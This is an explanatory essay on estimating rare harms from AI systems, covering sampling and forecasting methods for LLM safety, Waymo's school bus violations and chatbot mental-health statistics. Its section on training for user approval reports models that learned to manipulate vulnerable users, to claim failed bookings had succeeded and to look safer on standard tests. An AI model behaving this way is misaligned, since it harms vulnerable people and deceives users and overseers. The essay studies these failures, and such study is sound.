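Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on one reply per request. With repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. The choice between these two models could therefore depend on how often people will repeat a request.

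A request counts toward the 74% if just one of 10,000 replies is harmful, so the 74% is not evidence that Llama usually complies. For the other 26% of requests, which produced no harmful replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 harmful replies in 10,000.

Errors by the judge could also inflate the figures. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful reply to 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. Unless it wrongly flags Llama's replies more often than Olmo's, false alarms can explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

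### Importance sampling

Ten thousand replies per request is expensive, and still too few for a harm that occurs once in a million replies. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing replies from a second, less safe model and correcting for the difference. The estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where k is the number of replies and h(x_i) is 1 if reply x_i is harmful and 0 if not. The original model gives that reply with probability p(x_i), and the second model gives it with probability q(x_i).

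Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply to a request once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who samples 500 replies has a 95% chance of never seeing it. If the harmful reply appears once, the estimated rate is 1 in 500, twenty times too high.

Now suppose the second model gives the same harmful reply one time in five. In 500 samples it appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a harmful reply. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. If chance produced 110 appearances instead of 100, the estimate would be only 10% too high.

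This works only if the second model gives the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. If half of the original's harmful replies were of a kind the second almost never gives, the estimate would usually be half the true value, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size on prompts that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

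The main comparison leaves out requests that produced no harm in 10,000 ordinary samples. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing harm on each sample would produce none 37% of the time, so the method is least well checked on the rarest harms, where it would be most useful. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. The experiments covered only single replies from fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

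The wording of a request can matter more than the number of repetitions. Angell and colleagues used another language model to rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. The 28% figure is the highest of many estimates, so it isn't typical, but it means a very low probability for one wording is weak evidence about another.

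### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how dangerous the worst request will be when a model receives many more requests than in the test. For each test request, they measured the probability p of a harmful reply. They then converted it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher probability. The conversion is useful because of *extreme-value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a high score falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to much larger numbers of requests.

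For example, suppose the line implies that the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. Then −ln p has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6, and on a straight line it halves again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast chance is 1 in 10 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 3 for the worst of 100,000.

The main experiments used several versions of Claude and requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any harmful reply. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

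Across all the test sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio could still be a negligible difference. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

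A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm by sampling whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searching them for a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply anywhere, when each request gets a single reply:

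1 − Π(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the probability for request i. This can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. A million requests with a probability of 1 in a million each have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

These forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this in their experiments by drawing both sets from the same pool of generated requests. They didn't test forecasts for millions or billions of requests, or for attackers who change their approach after a refusal. Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among new requests accurately, but they split their rewordings at random, so the "new" requests were mostly rephrasings of ones already in the test.

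Neither method can measure the harm from dangerous inputs that are missing from the test set. Suppose one real request in 10,000 is of a kind that gets a harmful reply half the time. At ten million requests a day, that causes about 500 harmful replies daily. A random sample of 900 real requests has a 91% chance of containing none of that kind. The ten highest scores then all come from other requests, so the line through them doesn't account for these harmful replies.

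Importance sampling can't find a dangerous kind of request that is missing from the sample, because it needs a request to start from. A larger random sample would eventually include that kind, unless the test leaves out a whole category, such as long conversations or a particular language. In that case, an evaluator has to suspect the problem and add such inputs deliberately.

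## Testing chosen scenarios one by one

A random sample of traffic may contain no stopped school buses. In a scenario-based test, the evaluator sets up an encounter with one and scores it separately, so a failure isn't averaged with results from other driving. A car that drove past every stopped school bus would fail this test, even if it met so few of them that its crash rate per mile barely changed.

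### Building a test

The evaluator describes the situation in words, for example "a school bus has stopped ahead and children are getting off", and then lists what can vary. The bus may face towards the car or away from it, the road may have two lanes or five, and it may be dark outside. Other drivers may be passing the bus, and the car may be blocking it. Each combination of these values is one test case.

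The pass criterion is easy to set here because the law defines it. In Texas, for example, a driver must stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The evaluator can run thousands of cases in a simulator, or a few on a closed track with a real car and bus.

*Coverage* is the share of possible cases that the tests have sampled. Ten features that can each take four values give over a million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three particular values coincide. Coverage is also measured only against the cases someone has listed, so if nobody thought to list "the car is in the bus's way", the tests could reach 100% coverage without including it.

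### An attentive driver as the pass mark

"No collision" would be too strict a criterion for some situations. The child whom a Waymo car struck near a school in January 2026 had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA (2026). Whether any driver can stop in such a situation depends on speed and distance. If a car is travelling at speed v, and its driver reacts after t seconds and then brakes with deceleration a, the distance it needs is

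vt + v²/(2a)

For example, a car that reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 10 metres from 15. If a child appears 15 metres ahead, the car stops in time at 15 miles per hour but not at 25. The result therefore depends on when the test begins. A test that begins as the child appears, with the speed already fixed, measures the car's reactions but not whether it should have slowed down near a school.

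Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, described in 2022, measure its software against a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. Both are simulated in situations taken from human crash records, Waymo's own test driving and its engineers' knowledge. In a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, the software avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver avoided 62.5%. The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver. With so few crashes, the gap in collisions avoided could be only two or three crashes. The model driver is still a fairer comparison than the people who were actually driving, because a set of fatal crashes includes only drivers who failed to avoid one.

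These tests cover conflicts that another road user starts. A car that pulls past a stopped school bus starts the conflict itself, so it could pass every test and still endanger children.

Regulators use similar models. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021, comes with guidance on situations such as another vehicle cutting in. The guidance uses a model of a careful driver to identify the cut-ins in which such a driver could avoid a collision, and the system has to avoid a collision in those cases too. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, gives a broader framework for choosing and evaluating scenarios.

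A test can also produce a probability instead of a pass or a fail. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Collisions*, describe a method from the driverless vehicle company Nuro, where they work. Suppose a cyclist rides out in front of a car. The method finds the moment when the driver could first have noticed the danger and simulates the braking with a range of reaction times. It rates the severity of each simulated crash based on the speed of impact. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance of a crash with injuries, a 30% chance of a crash with only property damage and a 50% chance of no crash. The encounter counts as 0.2 of an injury crash and 0.3 of a property-damage crash.

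The team applied this to more than 300 recorded collisions and near misses. When Nuro's simulated software replaced the human who had to react, there were a quarter as many collisions, and the expected collision risk was 62% lower.

A learning algorithm can also set up the dangerous situations. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. To make the training manageable, they cut out the long stretches of driving where nothing dangerous could happen. They then drove a real automated car among these virtual vehicles on test tracks, and could estimate its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. As in importance sampling, they corrected the estimate for having made crashes more likely. The estimate still depends on knowing how often real drivers make such manoeuvres.

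### The school bus fault

Passing a scenario test with one version of a car's software is weak evidence that the next version will pass. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. This affected an existing feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A car stopping for a school bus sometimes wrongly registered that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first incident that Waymo attributes to the fault happened on September 22. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

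The federal investigation began on October 17 with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had one media report, from Atlanta, and knew of no crashes or injuries. In that report, the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened already. High mileage makes an average more precise, but it also gives a rare fault more chances to occur.

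The fullest count comes from Austin, where every school bus has cameras that film passing cars. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a November 20 letter from the district's lawyers, lists 19 violations. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. Waymo installed the new software gradually between November 5 and 17, so some of those five may have involved cars that didn't have it yet.

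The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo believed its software changes were sufficient and refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). The schools told bus drivers to make sure any driverless car had stopped completely before they opened the doors.

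Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. All of them already had the update, so the recall required no further change. Waymo's cars committed more violations in Austin on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

### A defect despite a good average

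When Waymo announced the recall, it defended itself with an average, citing "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It repeated the figure in January and said that its performance around school buses had improved materially since the update.

The figure is consistent with Waymo's published crash data, but it barely measures how safe the cars are around school buses. If one of the cars in Austin had injured a child, Waymo's count of injury crashes with pedestrians would have risen from 7 to 8, and its reduction against the human benchmark would have fallen from 93% to 91%.

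Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* proposes instead that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. Under this criterion, a good record elsewhere can't make up for passing a stopped school bus. Traffic law works the same way. Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every US state, and a driver can't contest the ticket by pointing to years without a crash.

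The recall also treated the behaviour as a property of the software, regardless of how often it occurred. Waymo knew of only 12 citations it could link to the fault, but it estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect because they all ran the same software. Average rates still played some part in the decision, since Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on a recall. Waymo also filed the recall voluntarily, so NHTSA didn't have to prove that the behaviour was a defect.

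Rough evidence suggests that Waymo did worse than human drivers in this situation. Austin's school district had issued 24 violations to Waymo, which Koopman estimated had only about 200 cars in the city. That is 12 violations per 100 cars, against something like 1 per 100 for human-driven cars. Waymo's violations were a tiny share of the more than 7,000 issued to drivers of all kinds because it had so few cars.

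Robotaxis also drive much further than private cars. NHTSA's estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles imply about 1,000 miles per car per week, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Correcting for mileage would leave Waymo with about three times the human rate. But the relevant exposure is how often each car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle, along with all its relevant tests and simulations, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

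### Testing the fix

Waymo reported that it had validated the update before installing it. The update may have corrected the fault Waymo had found, since other faults may have caused the later violations. Koopman objects that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit the videos, in which many of the cars never visibly stopped or slowed. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, also said that some cars didn't stop before reaching the bus. Koopman and Hafezizadeh are both critics of Waymo's response, but the district has the videos.

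The violation on January 12 had another cause, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. The empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A simulation of the driving software alone could not have caught this failure, because a person made the mistake. The test would have had to include the remote staff and the information on their screens.

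Waymo had also tested with real buses in early December, when the district lent it a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. Four hours could cover only a small part of what happens around buses in traffic, and Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, not as a final check of the fix.

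In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy had been adequate. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At most 10 of the 24 violations that Austin had counted by mid-January can have happened after that date. NHTSA therefore probably knows of incidents beyond Austin's count, but it keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

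Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In the autumn of 2025, Austin alone had averaged 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, Austin would have had about 30 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the query. If Waymo's record is complete and its cars were still meeting school buses as often, the improvement is real. That would be consistent with NHTSA's finding, since the later incidents could all have happened before the spring. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement in districts whose buses have no cameras.

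### What scenario tests miss

Testers can only write tests for situations they have imagined. The school bus fault was a milder version of this problem. Stopped school buses are an obvious thing to test, but the fault depended on an interaction between a new prediction method and an old feature. Records from the road can fill some of the gaps. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. Each fault found this way can become a permanent test for later releases.

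Developers can also limit where a system operates until they understand a failure. Koopman argues that Waymo should have kept its cars away from school buses that were picking up or dropping off children until it had solved the problem. Waymo took a similar step in 2026 after problems around construction zones. It reported to NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25 (Waymo, 2026).

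Simulators may also differ from the road. The simplest kind replays recorded traffic around the simulated car. If new software brakes earlier than the recorded car, the vehicle behind still follows its recorded path and may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked. Roy-Singh and colleagues therefore model how that driver would react. On their recorded scenes, the predicted number of collisions was within 1% of the true number. This is good evidence that the total is accurate, but errors in different kinds of conflict could cancel out. They also had too little data on swerving to model it automatically, so they relied on people to correct for it.

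A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the software until it passes them, without making it safer in similar cases. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some cases secret and changing the details each time. For example, if Waymo had used data on the light patterns of Austin's buses to improve its software, a good test would use buses from another district. Koopman suspects that software which learns driving as a whole, instead of using separately engineered parts, will be especially hard to correct one unusual case at a time. He offers this as a possible explanation for the school bus failures.

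Reporting the scenario results as a single pass rate can also hide concentrated failures. If software passes 990 of 1,000 cases, its pass rate is 99%, but all ten failures might involve school buses. Adding 1,000 easy cases would raise the rate to 99.5% without any change in the software. An evaluator can avoid this by listing every failure and naming in advance the situations in which a single failure would block a release.

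### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

Scenario results can also be used to estimate expected loss, if the evaluator knows how common each situation is:

expected loss = Σ f_s × q_s × c_s

Here f_s is the number of times situation s arises per million miles, q_s is the probability that the system fails in it, and c_s is the average harm from a failure. The situations must not overlap, and together they must cover all the driving that can cause harm.

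Suppose a car meets 100 stopped school buses per million miles and wrongly passes 5% of them, and one wrong pass in 10,000 injures a child. This adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.0001, or 0.0005 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate is about 0.66 per million miles. Even if the car passed every stopped school bus, these passes would add only 0.01, or about 1.5% of that rate. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate could therefore approve a car that never stopped for school buses, as long as it had 2% fewer injury crashes elsewhere.

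Counting deaths would make little difference. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023. That is about four a year, or roughly one in 10,000 American road deaths. If a car were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in this situation and as safe as them everywhere else, its overall death rate would be about 0.1% higher than theirs.

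Evaluators may also lack the numbers this calculation needs. The 24 recorded violations in Austin caused no collisions, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, that only puts an upper limit of about 12% on the chance that a violation causes a collision. The true chance is probably far lower, but the limit is more than a thousand times the one in 10,000 assumed above, while the violation itself is clear on video.

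Weighting lets developers compare software releases on total harm, even with few crashes. Nuro re-simulated 250,000 miles of its test driving with one software release. The conflicts that the software started added up to 0.4 expected injury crashes and 1.7 expected crashes with property damage. An ordinary count of injury crashes over that distance would most likely have been zero. The software also lowered the collision risk in 96% of the conflicts that other road users started. A developer would still have to examine the other 4% one by one, because the total doesn't show whether they have something in common.

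## Chatbots: low rates of harm among very many users

Conversations about suicide are a tiny share of what people use chatbots for, much as stopped school buses are a tiny part of driving. But a popular chatbot has so many users that a tiny share is a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes. Together these figures give the following counts:

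| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(Some users appear in more than one row. The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition than the user figure.)

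These figures measure users' distress, not harm that ChatGPT causes. Many of these people were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have received good help. To estimate harm, we would also need to know how often the replies made things worse. OpenAI said an update had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by about 65% for suicide and psychosis and 80% for emotional attachment. But it didn't give the starting rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

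The counts of distressed users are also uncertain, because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 0.05% of users have suicidal plans, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145% of all users, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

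### One count, many possible distributions

Suppose a chatbot with 800 million weekly users gives a million harmful replies a week. If each reply goes to a different person, one user in 800 gets a single harmful reply. If the replies are split evenly among 10,000 people, each of them gets 100. The average rate of harmful replies is the same in both cases.

The difference matters most for harms that build up, such as reinforcing a delusion. One reply that agrees with a false belief may have little effect, but a hundred in a week could help cut someone off from friends who disagree. The difference matters less when a single reply can do the damage, such as one that gives suicide instructions to someone in crisis.

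A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The total for a year would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but about 62 million, or 8% of a constant user base, if they were different people each week. The actual total is presumably in between, but OpenAI's figures are consistent with either extreme.

The shares of messages give a rough idea of how often affected users send such messages. For psychosis and mania, the share of messages is a seventh of the share of users. If the average user sends 21 messages a week, affected users send an average of about three that show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI rounded both shares, so the figure could be anywhere from one to five. This average could combine many people who sent one such message with a few who sent dozens.

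### Training a model on users' approval

Harm can become concentrated on a few users without any developer intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The training repeated these steps until the ratings stopped rising:

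1. The model replied to simulated users, whose backgrounds and opening messages another language model had written.
2. A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to write more replies like the first set and fewer like the second.

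In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to carry on. The model learned to give such replies within a few rounds. In another setting, a chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users gave low ratings when it told them about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

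Most people in therapy would probably not reward such encouragement, so the team also tried a mixed population in which only 2% of users did. The model received notes suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving appropriate advice to the rest.

Training on average approval can lead a chatbot to give harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. Suppose the vulnerable 2% rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. Giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets only 2.14. Giving harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else gets 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02, the highest of the three, even though it leaves every vulnerable user worse off than sound advice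 would.

Williams and colleagues then ran their models through standard tests of toxicity and of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The scores often didn't get worse, even for models trained on users who all rewarded harm. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

The main problem with those tests was probably their prompts rather than the averaging. The prompts were quiz questions, requests for feedback on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences, so they didn't include the kind of user the model had learned to target. A random sample of therapy conversations from the training setting would have been much more informative. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 150 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A language model acting as judge usually recognized the harm in this setting, though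 it was worse at recognizing subtler behaviour, such as talking a user out of a booking.

One attempted fix, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. But it did improve scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. A second, using a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from making them instead.

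### How much the simulation supports

The notes made the vulnerable users easy to recognize, so the team also tested less obvious clues. In one version, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the model had to distinguish them by how the conversation developed. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

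Half the users in these versions were vulnerable, so the results don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from such faint clues. A model that mistreated 20% of ordinary users would also be easy to catch from its average safety metrics. If a model can't tell users apart, harmful encouragement becomes less rewarding as vulnerable users become rarer.

The larger limitation is that all the ratings came from simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward harm, and they acknowledge that parts of the setup, such as a booking tool that always fails, are unrealistic. They wanted to show that targeted manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't specific to one model.

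Williams and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The study covered factual and coding questions, and models usually have no information about individual paid raters, unlike with users. It supports the claim that models learn to exploit mistakes in human feedback, but not the claim that they single out vulnerable people.

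### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

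Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour were generally good. The results were also good in an *A/B test*, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. The company decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' impressions.

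By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version first.

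The episode is only partly a case of an average hiding concentrated harm. The sycophancy was widespread enough to become clear within days, and the release checks missed it mainly because none of them measured it. Breaking down the A/B results by group might not have helped, because the people the model misled could have been among those who liked it most.

The potential for serious harm was probably much more concentrated, because flattery is riskier for someone in a manic episode than for someone who wants comments on a cover letter. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a week-long A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them.

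### Harm in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic. They studied what they call *disempowerment*, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. One model filtered out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

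About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076%) carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about being under surveillance. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis.

Those figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably too low, because people who later regret following advice may never return to say so.

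The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about health. For software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. Claude's average would therefore fall if a larger share of conversations were about programming, even if the rate for each subject stayed the same.

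Sharma and colleagues checked for this kind of mix shift in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period. Riskier subjects became more common, but the rates within those subjects rose too, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain the whole increase. A change in the mix of users might explain the rest, because people choose whether to rate a conversation. If better models give them fewer technical failures to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the ratings.

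The ratings also support one assumption behind the simulation by Williams and colleagues, that some real users approve of potentially harmful replies. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often including expressions of regret, of having acted against their own values. Approval ratings may therefore detect harm only when users notice it.

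This doesn't mean training on human preferences makes the problem worse. The team also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither reduced the share of such answers nor increased it substantially.

### How far to trust the automatic ratings

In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the rating that matters most here. The initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues say that their rates aren't precise.

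False alarms could matter more than missed cases. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The detailed summaries of users' delusions and regrets make it unlikely that most of the cases are false alarms, but they don't establish the exact rate.

The study also rated each conversation separately and didn't follow users from one to the next. Its breakdown by subject shows where the risk was concentrated, but the 1,140 severe cases could have come from 1,140 people or from a much smaller number who kept returning. Each conversation counted equally, whether it was a single question about a recipe or more than 100 exchanges long.

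### What published safety rates can reveal

Developers describe the safety testing of major new models in documents called *system cards*. A typical measure is the share of test conversations in which the model responds as the developer wants. OpenAI's mental health figures from October 2025 break this down by topic, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each:

| Topic | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
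|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI deliberately chose cases likely to cause failures, so the remaining failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, for example, would not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 of them each week.

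The breakdown by topic is useful because an average across the three would have given the earlier model 51%, hiding how badly it did on psychosis and mania. But each topic's figure is still an average. If 2% of the conversations about suicide were in one language and the updated model failed all of them, it could still score 91% by responding well in 93% of the others. A breakdown by language would show that failure if the test included more conversations in that language than the 20 or so that make up 2%. A breakdown by language wouldn't show a failure that affected teenagers in every language.

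These rates also cover only what the model writes. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report of a different failure, in which parents weren't alerted. If every reply to the teenager were appropriate, the model's score would be the same whether or not the alert was sent.

Clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two groups of users could come from differences between the clinicians.

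Tests of long conversations could also reveal harm to people who talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations, but how reliable that is depends on whether the figure counts replies or whole conversations. If 99% of replies succeed and failures are independent, only about 37% of conversations with 100 replies will have no failures.

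### Testing with simulated people in crisis

The research nonprofit Transluce published an independent test in August 2026 that compares models across different kinds of user. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic.

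The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The conversations were with simulated people in crisis, many designed as difficult cases, so even a model that reinforced delusions or mania in 36% of them could have a tiny average rate in ordinary use.

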